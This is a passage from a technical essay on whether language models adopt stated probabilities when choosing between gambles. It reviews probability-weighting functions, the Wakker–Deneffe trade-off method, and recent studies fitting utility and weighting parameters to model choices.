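Psychologists usually describe the same behavior without mentioning beliefs. They use a probability weighting function, which gives the weight each stated probability has in a person's choices. In most experiments the curve is shaped like a backward S, meaning that people act as if small probabilities were larger than stated and large ones smaller. Prelec, in *The Probability Weighting Function*, puts the crossing point, where the weight equals the stated probability, at about one third. In Viscusi's formula q equals p only when p equals the prior r, so a crossing point of one third corresponds to a prior of one third.

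The next table compares Viscusi's average (w = 0.8, r = ⅓) with a Prelec-type curve, exp(−(−ln p)^0.65).

| Stated probability | Viscusi's average | Prelec's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 15% | 18% |
| 50% | 47% | 45% |
| 90% | 79% | 79% |
| 99% | 86% | 95% |

The two are hard to tell apart except near certainty, so the shape of a curve like this is not enough alone to conclude that the agent doubts the stated odds. The crossing point also differs slightly from the one predicted by the simplest version of Viscusi's theory, which is one half for a gamble with two outcomes.

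*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the function gets its shape because the brain stores a probability as a noisy signal, then makes its best estimate from the signal and a prior. In this account, three effects distort the estimate. It cannot go below 0 or above 1, so noise near either end pushes it inward. The prior pulls it toward probabilities that the person meets often. The estimate also shifts away from regions where the signal is precise, which the researchers found to be near 0 and 1.

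The account predicted behavior better than fixed weighting curves did in data from 86 people who judged what share of a cloud of dots had a certain color, and in data on pricing and choosing between lotteries. It also outperformed an earlier model, which averages the probability with a fixed anchor and gives the anchor the most weight near 50%. In a new experiment, the shares of dots clustered around two values. People's priors shifted to match, while the signal remained most precise near 0 and 1.

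If the account is right, w isn't constant, and Viscusi's formula will exaggerate the error near certainty. The prior depends on what the agent has recently seen, which for a language model might include the odds in earlier prompts of the same conversation. The noise is harder to apply to a language model, because the model reads "90%" as exact text and doesn't have to estimate it from a cloud of dots.

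### The trade-off method

*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) gives a method for measuring utilities without knowing how the agent distorts the odds. Both options are gambles on the same event, with the same stated probability, and the researcher varies a prize.

1. Choose a starting prize x₀ and two side prizes, a smaller one g and a larger one G.
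2. Find the prize x₁ that makes the agent indifferent between "x₁ if the event happens, g otherwise" and "x₀ if the event happens, G otherwise".
3. Put x₁ in the place of x₀ and find the prize x₂ that restores indifference.

If the agent acts on a credence of q in the event, the first match implies

q·u(x₁) + (1 − q)·u(g) = q·u(x₀) + (1 − q)·u(G)

which we can rearrange as

q·[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − q)·[u(G) − u(g)]

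The second match gives the same equation with x₂ and x₁ in place of x₁ and x₀. The right-hand side has not changed, so

u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀)

The credence has dropped out, so it could be 10% or 90%, and it could mix a stated probability with a prior in any proportion, as long as it is the same in both questions and not zero. The researcher need not state a number. Wakker and Deneffe point out that the word "probably" will do if the agent gives it the same weight each time. The method also works for agents with a weighting function, although in some theories a prize's weight depends on whether it is the better or the worse one in the gamble. To guard against this, the researcher can choose side prizes that are both smaller than x₀. *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory* suggests that this precaution may matter little. When the ranking of the payoffs changed, the relative weights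 moved by at most about 3%, whereas the standard theory predicted changes of 20% to 40%.

In Wakker and Deneffe's main experiment, people imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and chose between two operations. The common operation would give them 5 more years of life with the first disease and 6 with the second. The new one would give only 2 years with the first disease but more with the second, and people said how many years the second figure would have to be for the operations to seem equally good. The average answer was 11.3 years. The experimenters then replaced the 6 years with each person's own answer and asked again, and so on. The next three averages were 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. Each step adds the same amount of utility, so on a scale from 0 for 6 years to 1 for 31.5, the utilities of 11.3, 17.0 and 23.1 years are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

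Twenty of the subjects then measured the same three lifespans with ordinary standard gambles. These should have given 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 again, but the averages were 0.535, 0.698 and 0.875. Partial belief cannot fully explain this, because under Viscusi's formula it spreads recorded utilities apart. Neighboring values should then differ by at least 0.25, but they differ by less than 0.18. The backward-S curve doesn't fit either. Prelec's version above would give about 0.19, 0.57 and 0.86, which is close for the longest lifespan but far too low for the shortest. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that people are also especially drawn to a certain outcome, and that they pay too much attention to the risk when they have to answer with a probability. A forced-choice prompt still offers a certain outcome, but it avoids the second problem because the model never has to name a number.

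The trade-off method has its own drawbacks. It requires prizes that vary in fine steps, such as years or dollars, so it can't directly compare a library and a hospital. Each question uses the previous answer, so errors build up. Subjects can also save effort by adding the same amount every time, as 16 of the 81 did. A language model that did this would appear to value every additional dollar equally.

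### When the distortion depends on the prize

The credence cancels only if it stays the same when the prizes change. Suppose a model values every dollar equally, the stated probability is 50%, the side prizes are $10 and $16, and the starting prize is $20.

| Credence on which the model acts | x₁ | x₂ | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every prize | $26 | $32 | $6 and $6 |
| 40% for every prize | $29 | $38 | $9 and $9 |
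| 50% for prizes up to $30, 40% above | $26 | $37.50 | $6 and $11.50 |

In the first two rows, the steps are equal in dollars, and the researcher correctly concludes that every dollar has the same value. The model in the last row believes the stated odds less when the prize is large. It needs $37.50 to make up for its doubt, so the researcher will wrongly conclude that additional money matters much less to it above $26. Wakker and Deneffe recommend repeating the procedure with different side prizes as a check, but that would hardly help here. With side prizes of $13 and $16, two smaller steps lead from $20 to $26 and the next two lead to $36.75, which ordinary noise would make indistinguishable from $37.50.

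People's distortions seem to depend on what is at stake. In a second experiment, with money, Wakker and Deneffe found utility curves of much the same shape as for years of life. Yet the standard gambles for money gave 0.358, 0.563 and 0.793, considerably closer to the correct values than the gambles for years of life did. *Managed Expectations Theory* (2025) proposes that people deliberately keep their expectations pessimistic so that the result will please them more. In its data, good outcomes that people called "likely" happened far more often than bad outcomes they called "likely". It also finds that good outcomes please people more when they had seemed less likely beforehand. If so, the utility of the prize also changes with the odds, and no method that treats utility as fixed can be quite right.

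In many prompts for language models, the uncertain event and the outcome are the same thing, as in "a 10% chance that a flood ruins the town". If the researcher replaces the flood with an earthquake or a factory closure, the model's prior changes along with the harm, so the believed probabilities don't cancel. To use the trade-off method, the researcher would have to attach the probability to a separate event, such as one coin toss that decides every gamble, and vary only what the town gains or loses.

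## Do language models use the stated odds in plain money gambles?

A prompt that offers "a 70% chance of $100" gives no real-world details, so a model has little reason to hold its own view of the odds. If models ignored stated probabilities in these gambles, they would be unlikely to adopt them in a story about floods. In recent experiments, models that reason before answering make almost exactly the choices that follow from the stated odds. Models that answer immediately are less reliable, and estimates of how much they distort the odds vary enormously.

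### Utilities from inconsistent choices

Mazeika and colleagues tested stated odds as part of a much larger project that measured how 23 models ranked 500 outcomes. These outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, too many to test them all, so their program started with a random set of pairs, then concentrated on outcomes that it had rarely compared and that had similar estimated utilities.

A model's answers to the same question can vary, and the researchers used this variation to measure utility. They assumed that the utility of an outcome x fluctuates from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance v(x). The chance that the model picks x over y is then

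P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(v(x) + v(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If x has a mean utility of 1.0, y has 0.4, and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x with probability Φ(0.6), or 73% of the time.

This formula gives the distances between utilities as well as their order, because it assumes that a model chooses more consistently when the difference in utility is larger. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split, which represents indifference, and the fitted utilities then predicted the models' other choices better.

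To test whether models use stated odds, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility to each gamble, as they did for other options. They compared it with the gamble's expected utility, calculated from the utilities of its prizes. Suppose $100 has a fitted utility of 0.8 and winning nothing has −0.4. An even chance of the two has an expected utility of 0.2, so if its fitted utility is 0.35, the gap is 0.15. The average gap was smaller in more capable models.

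The standard gamble measures distances by odds, and Mazeika and colleagues measured them by consistency, so it is informative that the two scales agree better in stronger models. But the result says little about whether those models believe the odds. For an agent that acts on a mixture of the stated probability p and its prior r, the gap between the two prizes' utilities carries over into an error of

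(1 − w)·|p − r|·(difference in utility)

In the example above, the difference is 1.2. With an adoption weight w of 0.8 and a prior of 50%, the error is 0.096 when the prompt states 90% and zero when it states 50%. We therefore can't use an even-chance gamble to detect partial belief in an agent whose prior is also even. The gap may also shrink because stronger models choose more consistently, which makes all the fitted utilities more accurate.

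### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 20 models and 360 Americans to choose between the same gambles. The study used only three pairs of gambles, similar to classic examples from behavioral economics but with different numbers, so that models could not recall the usual answers.

| First option | Second option | Expected values |
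|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

Each pair also had a version with losses instead of gains. Some prompts stated the odds, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option and left the model to work out the odds. The researchers also varied the order of the options and whether they asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a mathematical one. This made 324 questions, which each model answered ten times.

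The leading models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues call reasoning models, chose much as an expected-value maximizer would. Across all versions of the questions, the correlation between their choices and the maximizer's was between 0.86 and 1. For the conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), it was below 0.5. The correlation between two models was usually about 0.9 or more if they were in the same group and about 0.6 or less if they were not. The conversational models were also much more sensitive to the order of the options and to whether the question concerned gains or losses.

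Conversational models were not simply imitating people, since the highest correlation between any leading model and the human subjects was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. The human subjects' correlation with the expected-value maximizer was only 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

When a history of payoffs replaced the stated odds, every leading model moved away from maximizing expected value. Ge and colleagues call this the description–history gap. It was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. Smaller reasoning models with public weights also showed large gaps. People, by contrast, came closer to maximizing expected value.

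A model has to count and average to use a history of payoffs, so a large gap may reflect weak arithmetic rather than a tendency to discount the data. Many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, so prompt length was not the obstacle. A researcher who wants to give a model known odds would do better to state them as numbers.

### Adoption or arithmetic?

The three pairs are enough to put a lower limit on the adoption weight of a model that always picks the higher expected value. Suppose the model values every dollar equally, fully trusts the certain $3,500, and has the same prior r for every gamble. To take the 80% chance of $5,000, it must act on a probability above 70%:

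0.8w + (1 − w)·r > 0.7

To prefer the 20% chance of $4 to the 10% chance of $7, it must satisfy

4·[0.2w + (1 − w)·r] > 7·[0.1w + (1 − w)·r]

which simplifies to w > 30·r·(1 − w). With a prior of 50%, this requires a w above 0.94. A lower prior makes the condition easier to meet but makes the $5,000 gamble less attractive, and with a prior of 10% that gamble requires a w above 0.86. No prior is compatible with both choices if w is below 0.84. When the prompt stated the odds, GPT-5.1 chose as the maximizer would almost every time, so on these assumptions it gave them at least 84% of the weight.

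But a model could make the same choices by multiplying 0.8 by 5,000 and comparing the result with 3,500, without expecting anything about a draw. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) prints some of the reasoning that Alibaba's small Qwen3 models wrote before answering. When asked to choose between $20 and $30, Qwen3-8B wrote that an AI cannot receive money, and considered answering "Indifferent" for that reason. This doubt applies equally to both options, so it need not change which one a model picks. But if a model answers "Indifferent" because it expects no payment, the answer doesn't show how it values the money.

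A test can separate a model's adoption of a stated probability from its arithmetic only when the prompt contains a reason to doubt the number. Plain gambles contain no such reason, so they are the easiest case. A high adoption weight in these gambles is good evidence that a model can use a probability correctly, but the model may give a stated probability less weight when it has other information about the event.

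The newest models named in these experiments are GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They are older than GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, which followed the probability they were instructed to use in the coin experiments of *Same Answer, Different Future*.

### Estimates of probability weighting

Researchers often summarize a model's choices by fitting a utility curve and a probability weighting function together. In the most common version, a prize of x dollars has utility x^σ. If σ is 1, every dollar is worth the same, and if σ is below 1, each extra dollar is worth less than the last. A second parameter, γ, sets the shape of the weighting function. When γ is 1, the model weights each prize by its stated probability. Values below 1 produce the backward S-shaped curve common in people's choices, and values above 1 make small probabilities count for less than stated.

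Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, estimated these numbers for seven models from 35 choices that economists had designed for a study in Vietnam. In one series, the safer option paid $40 with a 30% chance and $10 otherwise. The riskier one paid a large prize with a 10% chance and $5 otherwise, and that prize rose step by step from $68 to $1,700. An expected-value maximizer switches to the riskier option when the prize reaches $150. The researchers told the open models not to reason. They let GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason but forbade them to calculate expected values.

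The table compares some of these estimates with those of Ge and colleagues. Its fourth column shows the weight that each fitted γ implies for stated probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Model | Study and prompt | γ | Weights for 10%, 50%, 90% | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Ge and colleagues, stated odds | 0.81 | 14%, 48%, 84% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | Ge and colleagues, histories | 0.99 | 10%, 50%, 90% | 1.01 |
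| GPT-4.1 | Ge and colleagues, stated odds | 2.17 | 1%, 32%, 88% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ge and colleagues, stated odds | 0.89 | 12%, 50%, 87% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Wang, Lin and colleagues, no expected values | 0.81 | 14%, 49%, 84% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Wang, Lin and colleagues, no expected values | 2.89 | 0.1%, 21%, 82% | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ge and colleagues, stated odds | 0.75 | 16%, 47%, 81% | 0.84 |
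| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Wang, Lin and colleagues, no reasoning | 3.65 | 0.03%, 13%, 76% | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Wang, Lin and colleagues, no reasoning | 0.58 | 19%, 40%, 68% | 0.53 |

Tak and colleagues used a different weighting formula for Qwen3-4B. They found that, with reasoning switched on, the model weighted probabilities almost exactly as stated and valued money almost in proportion to its amount.

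The stated-odds questions can hardly distinguish distorted odds from a curved utility, so they are weak evidence for what the table seems to show, which is the strange result that GPT-5.1 distorts stated odds more than odds it has worked out from a history. Suppose a model is indifferent between $25 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. It may weight the chance correctly and value money by its square root, since √25 = 0.5 × √100, or it may value every dollar equally and give the 50% a weight of only 25%. More choices help separate these explanations only if they vary the prizes and the odds in the right ways.

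All three of Ge and colleagues' pairs consist of options with a single prize and nothing otherwise. If the weight of a probability were simply p^γ, the value of such an option would be

p^γ·x^σ

Doubling both γ and σ squares the value of every option, so the ranking stays the same. Choices in such gambles, however many there are, would therefore fit γ = 1 and σ = 1 or γ = 2 and σ = 2 equally well. Ge and colleagues used a formula that is not exactly a power of p but behaves similarly. When they changed how the model of choice treated losses, the estimates for GPT-5.1 moved from a σ of 0.87 and a γ of 0.81 to a σ of 1.33 and a γ of 1.16. The first estimates describe an agent that overweights small chances and values each extra dollar less than the last, and the second describe the opposite on both counts. Yet under both sets of estimates, GPT-5.1 would choose the option with the higher expected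 value in all three pairs, as would an agent with no distortion.

The estimates for people are even less stable. The same change moved their σ from 0.87 to 0.04 and their γ from 0.79 to 0.13, with almost no effect on the average prediction error. Ge and colleagues warn against reading the parameters as precise measurements. The history questions probably give better estimates because they include many more combinations of frequencies.

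Inconsistent choices can also be mistaken for curvature in the utility function. Wang, Lin and colleagues used a fixed formula to convert the difference in utility between options into the chance of choosing each one, with no separate parameter for how consistently the model chooses. Under that formula, an agent with σ = 1 picks $60 over $50 more than 99.99% of the time. An agent that picked the $60 only 66% of the time would get a fitted σ of 0.5, even though the choice involves no risk and the agent may just be careless. The low σ they found for most models may therefore partly reflect inconsistent choices.

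Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted many kinds of utility curve but took the stated odds as given, so any distortion of the odds would show up as a curved utility. Their best curve predicted 94% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's choices, but only 60% of the choices of a small model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Guessing between two options would be right about half the time, so we can learn very little from the small model's curve about how it values money.

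A model may appear risk averse because it treats the stated figures as unreliable. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered twelve models a choice between investments, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation instead of odds. One example compares a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. Every model was risk averse, meaning it would give up some return for a lower standard deviation. But a risk-neutral model would choose the same way if it had learned to expect less than the stated return when that return was high.

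### Does reasoning explain the disagreement?

Comparisons between closely related models provide the best evidence that reasoning matters. Ge and colleagues compared ordinary versions of Qwen and Olmo, two families of models with public weights, with versions trained for mathematical reasoning. In both families, the reasoning versions behaved more like expected-value maximizers when the prompt stated the odds. Tak and colleagues found that models violated the axioms of expected utility less often with reasoning switched on.

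Reasoning can also explain why GPT-5 Mini has such a distorted curve in the table. Wang, Lin and colleagues had forbidden it to do the calculation that reasoning models seem to rely on, so that the models would answer intuitively, as human subjects are supposed to. The result is informative about a model's intuitive answers, but a poor guide to how it would use stated odds without that restriction.

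A model asked to explain its choice may still choose before it reasons. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models closer to expected value, but asking for mathematics often undid part of the gain. The prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus the explanation, so a model that wrote the letter first had chosen before it did any mathematics. The researchers did not test asking for the explanation before the letter.

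Much of the disagreement between the two studies must come from the fitting and the format of the questions, rather than from reasoning or the choice of model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, had a γ of 0.75 in one study and 3.65 in the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same γ in both but very different values of σ. The studies used different gambles and different noise formulas, and Wang, Lin and colleagues also kept the model's recent decisions in the prompt.

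Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report an extreme example in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. They showed five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, ten boxes of two types, in splits from 6:4 to 9:1. One box contained a coin. The model had to bet between 5% and 95% of its points on which type of box held the coin, and a correct guess doubled the bet. They estimated a "probability distortion" of 4.3 to 5.0 for the models and 2.9 for people, where 1 means no distortion. They concluded that the models treat likely events as even more likely than they are.

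That conclusion depends on how the formula works. If r is the share of red boxes and the player has no bias toward either color, the formula gives the probability of choosing red as

r^α/(r^α + (1 − r)^α)

where α is the distortion. With six red boxes out of ten, an α of 1 implies that the player picks red 60% of the time, and an α of 5 that it does so 88% of the time. But red is the better guess every time. A player who understands the odds perfectly and always picks the likelier color will therefore get a very high α, and the models nearly always did pick it.

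The bets give a better idea of how the models used the odds. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their points whatever the odds, while people bet more as the odds improved. A player who wants the most points on average should always bet the maximum, since even a 60% chance of doubling the bet is favorable. So these two models' steady bets don't show that they ignored the odds. GPT-4o's bets are harder to explain, because they were moderate and hardly changed as the odds improved. In versions of the task set in economics or medicine, GPT-4o no longer always chose the likelier type.

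Some evidence from older models goes against the claim that stronger models use odds better. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked models six classic questions that psychologists had used to show that people's preferences violate expected utility. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. Telling the models to think like a rational investor modestly reduced such answers. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the larger models more human-like. Another possibility is that larger models remember the published answers better, a problem Ge and colleagues tried to avoid by changing the numbers.

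An assigned role can also override the stated odds. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to pretend to be afraid, it almost never gambled, and the fitted curve gave low weight even to high stated probabilities. One of the models' printed traces includes the reasoning that the user wanted it to act afraid and that a frightened person would prefer certainty. The low weight therefore need not reflect doubt about the odds, but a researcher who fitted only a weighting function would still record the acting as a distortion of probability.

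### Words in place of percentages

People often describe chances with words like "likely", which a model must interpret before acting on them. Wang, Lin and colleagues offered models a choice between a stated chance of $100 and a chance described by one of 14 phrases. They varied the stated chance from 5% to 95% in steps of ten percentage points and looked for the value at which the model chose each option half the time. The same kind of matching gives Clara's credence in Merlin. The last three columns show the matching chances for three of the models, and the column for people comes from earlier research.

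| Phrase | People | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | over 95% | over 95% | over 95% |
| Highly likely | 90% | over 95% | 71% | 61% |
| Likely | 80% | 65% | 50% | 46% |
| Possible | 60% | 55% | under 5% | under 5% |
| Uncertain | 50% | under 5% | under 5% | under 5% |
| Unlikely | 25% | under 5% | under 5% | under 5% |

The models mostly ranked the phrases as people do, but they usually chose a number over a word. GPT-5 Mini chose a 5% chance of $100 over a "possible" $100 and over an "uncertain" $100. It may interpret "possible" as "very improbable", but the same explanation doesn't work for "uncertain". If it is uncertain whether you will win, it is equally uncertain whether you will not. Each outcome would then have a probability below 5%, and the two would add up to less than 10% instead of 100%.

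Emil, who disliked the urn with unknown contents, showed the same pattern in a milder form. Tak and colleagues found a similar preference in Qwen3-4B, which strongly favored a known 50% chance over a draw from an unknown mixture. A matching chance for a vague phrase therefore depends on both what the model thinks the phrase means and how much it dislikes vagueness.

Wang, Lin and colleagues then replaced the percentages in their 35 choices with phrases. They selected the phrases separately for each of the five open models, using the matching chances, and rescaled each pair of chances to add up to 100%. With phrases in both options, γ rose from 0.75 to 1.48 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 0.90 to 1.74 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and fell from 0.87 to 0.66 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The estimates should have stayed about the same if each phrase and its matching percentage were interchangeable.

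Some of this instability may come from the choice of phrases. For the Llama model, the experiment replaced 30% with "likely" and 70% with "almost certain". A gamble that is "likely" to pay $40 and "almost certain" to pay $10 instead makes no sense, even if the numbers add up after rescaling. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether models give a word a constant weight, which is all the trade-off method would need.

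## What happens when the model has its own view of the scenario?

Models have read a great deal about elections, promotions and border disputes, so when a gamble depends on one of these, a model has background knowledge that may conflict with the stated probability. If it adopts the stated probability, that knowledge should make no difference to its choice. There still seem to be no direct measurements of the adoption weight in gambles of this kind. The closest experiments suggest that models use their own beliefs for whatever the prompt leaves out, and that models from 2025 often fell back on those beliefs when a premise contradicted them. It is less clear whether models also override an explicit percentage with their own view.

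### When the prompt gives no odds

In the implicit lotteries of Mazeika and colleagues, the model has to supply the odds itself. One option was that a Democrat wins the US presidency in 2028. An agent that maximizes expected utility would value this option at the average value of a win by each possible Democratic candidate, weighted by how likely that candidate is to be the winner. The value models gave the option was roughly equal to this weighted average, and the gap was smaller in models that scored higher on a general knowledge test (a correlation of −0.68). Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models take the underlying events into account when they assess an option, rather than just plugging numbers into a formula.

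That may be right, but the election is an easy test. Suppose a model gives wins by three candidates utilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. If its credences in them, given a Democratic win, are 60%, 30% and 10%, the average is 0.55. If the credences are reversed, it is 0.65. The average must lie between 0.5 and 0.7 whatever the credences are, so a close match is weak evidence about whom the model expects to win. A model could even pass without averaging anything, if it likes or dislikes all these options mainly because they mention Democrats. An event whose possible results differ widely in value, such as an operation that either cures or kills the patient, would be a better test of the model's credences.

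### Hard work and promotion

Mazeika and colleagues also wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states, two end states and the probabilities of reaching each end state from each starting state. One scenario was about working hard to get a promotion. Suppose the chance of promotion is 70% for someone who works hard and 20% for someone who doesn't, and that promotion has a utility of 1 and no promotion has a utility of 0. A model that values hard work only as a means to promotion should then assign a utility of 0.7 to working hard and 0.2 to not working hard. The researchers chose the rewards for the end states that best reproduced the model's utilities for all four states. The remaining error was much smaller in larger models.

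They then replaced the realistic odds with unrealistic ones, under which hard work made promotion less likely, and the error stayed high. But the paper does not describe showing the models the odds. Its standard prompt contains only the two outcomes to compare, and the researchers appear to use the odds only to calculate what the utilities should be. If so, the models answered the same questions both times and only the standard of comparison changed, so the result is not evidence that models fail to adopt stated probabilities.

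The result then shows that the models' utilities reflect their own view that hard work is usually rewarded. Mazeika and colleagues interpret it similarly, as evidence that some of the utilities depend on causal links between outcomes and that models value certain outcomes as means to an end. Part of the effect could also come from models valuing hard work in itself, as many people do.

A small change would turn the experiment into a measurement of the adoption weight w. Suppose the prompt does state the odds, and the model's own credences are the realistic 70% and 20%. Let h be any extra value that it places on hard work for its own sake. When the stated odds are realistic too, they agree with the model's credences, so w makes no difference and the gap in utility between working hard and not working hard is

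0.7 − 0.2 + h = 0.5 + h

If the prompt swaps the two percentages, the model acts on a mixture of the stated odds and its own, and the gap becomes

[0.2w + 0.7(1 − w)] − [0.7w + 0.2(1 − w)] + h = 0.5 − w + h

The gap therefore shrinks by exactly w, whatever h is. It would not change if the model ignored the prompt (w = 0), and it would shrink by 1, the full utility difference between promotion and no promotion, if the model fully adopted the stated odds (w = 1).

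### Premises that contradict what the model knows

Researchers have measured more directly how models handle a false premise, though not a false probability. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 that one event causes another, then asked a yes-or-no question whose answer depended on combining that premise with something the model had learned in training. Guessing would be right half the time.

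| How the premise relates to the model's knowledge | Example | Accuracy without extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with it | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Adds to it | Excessive rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | About 60–75% |
| Contradicts it | Excessive rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cactuses grow? | About 50% |

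Training GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy to about 90% when the premise added new information, but helped only slightly when the premise contradicted facts the model had already learned. Yamin and colleagues suspect that the problem comes partly from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which rewards agreement with known facts.

These results do not show that the models rejected the premise half the time. Their accuracy was also poor when there was nothing to reject, as with Timmy and his vegetables, so some of the errors probably came from difficulty combining a new premise with a known fact. The "correct" answer in the cactus example is also debatable, because someone who accepts that rain makes deserts expand may still think that it drowns cactuses. Both models are now old, and the three newer models that Li and colleagues tested always used the probability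 they were told to use. However, that probability concerned an imaginary coin, about which the models had no competing view.

If a model does waver between a premise and its own knowledge, its choices will look different from those of a model that averages the two. Consider a model for which the ruin of a river town is 40 times as bad as the cost of a flood barrier, and whose own credence in a flood is 2%. It should buy the barrier when the probability it acts on is above 1 in 40, or 2.5%. If it gives the stated probability p half the weight every time, it switches when

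0.5p + 0.5 × 2% = 2.5%, so p = 3%

Another model adopts the stated probability in half of its conversations and ignores it in the rest. When it ignores the number, it always declines to buy the barrier, so it buys in only about half of its conversations at every stated probability above 2.5%, even at 90%. A researcher who treats an even split as indifference would conclude that this model is indifferent at almost every stated probability. Fitting utilities to many pooled conversations could hide the difference, but plotting choices against the stated probability would show it.

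### Wording and form

How much weight a model gives to new information depends partly on who seems to vouch for it. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models how likely a conclusion was before and after they read one more sentence. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly if people are holding a water-splashing festival nearby. Some prompts presented the new sentence as something else the model had learned, and others as something "someone said".

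In all 15 model setups, the new sentence moved the estimate in the expected direction, by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, it moved the estimate 2.0 to 8.9 points further when the model had "learned" it than when it was hearsay. In the seven setups for which Jhang reports the comparison, hearsay also made the estimate more likely to move in the wrong direction, as if some models treated "someone said" as evidence that the claim was false. That would violate the formula for partial belief, in which the adoption weight can't be negative.

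Jhang's new information was always a sentence about the situation rather than a number, and the dataset records only which way each sentence should move the estimate. We therefore can't tell whether models gave too little weight to hearsay or too much to plain statements. But a researcher who writes "experts put the chance at 10%" instead of "there is a 10% chance" should expect a different adoption weight.

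Li and colleagues' coin experiments suggest that the form of evidence can matter more than its amount. The researchers gave nine open models the same 64 tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails, and measured how many new tosses this evidence was worth to each model. For an ideal reasoner, it would be worth 64 in either form. Depending on the model, the list was worth between 20 and 53 tosses, and the count between 9 and 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

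Against 16 new tosses, those extremes for the count correspond to 36% and 90% of the total weight. A prompt that gives the river's record as "six floods in 64 years" may therefore carry much more or much less weight against a stated probability than a list of the same years would. The weight also depends on the question. In one case, Li and colleagues asked two questions with the same correct answer about a probability that came from a source. No amount of evidence changed the answer to one question, but in the other the stated probability counted as much as 54 tosses. This is another reason to estimate the adoption weight from choices rather than from reported probabilities. Models that reasoned first and wrote out the counts did much better, and gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 whether they appeared as a count or a list.

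### The same gamble in different stories

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, put the same set of gambles into several stories. The options were always half a point for certain, a 50% chance of 1 point, or a 25% chance of 2 points, so each was worth half a point on average. The points stood for market share, career progress, a lead in a championship game, or control of territory or trade. One version of each story emphasized an opportunity for gain and the other a threat of loss. Payne asked GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without extended reasoning) to choose 25 times in each version.

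| Story | Chose the certain half point, gain version | Chose the certain half point, loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Naval crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Trade dispute | 82% | 88% |
| Career move | 42% | 87% |

In the game and the two military crises, the models took more risks when facing a loss, as people often do. They did the opposite in the career story, and facing a loss made little difference in the merger and trade stories. Models that reasoned at length were no less affected. Payne concludes that models have absorbed human rules of thumb along with human language, and that each kind of story activates different rules.

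The stories may have had such large effects because the three options had the same expected value. An agent that cares only about points has no reason to prefer any of them, so even a slight further consideration can decide its choice. In Ge and colleagues' plain money gambles, where one option was better on average, reasoning models nearly always found it. Payne's results don't show how much expected value a model would give up to suit the story.

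Did the stories change the models' credences or their utilities? Let zero points have utility 0. A model prefers the 25% gamble to the certain half point if

q·u(2 points) > u(half a point)

where q is the credence on which it acts. A model that adopts the stated 25% must value 2 points more than four times as much as half a point. A model that values all points equally must act on a credence above 25%. The choice itself fits either explanation.

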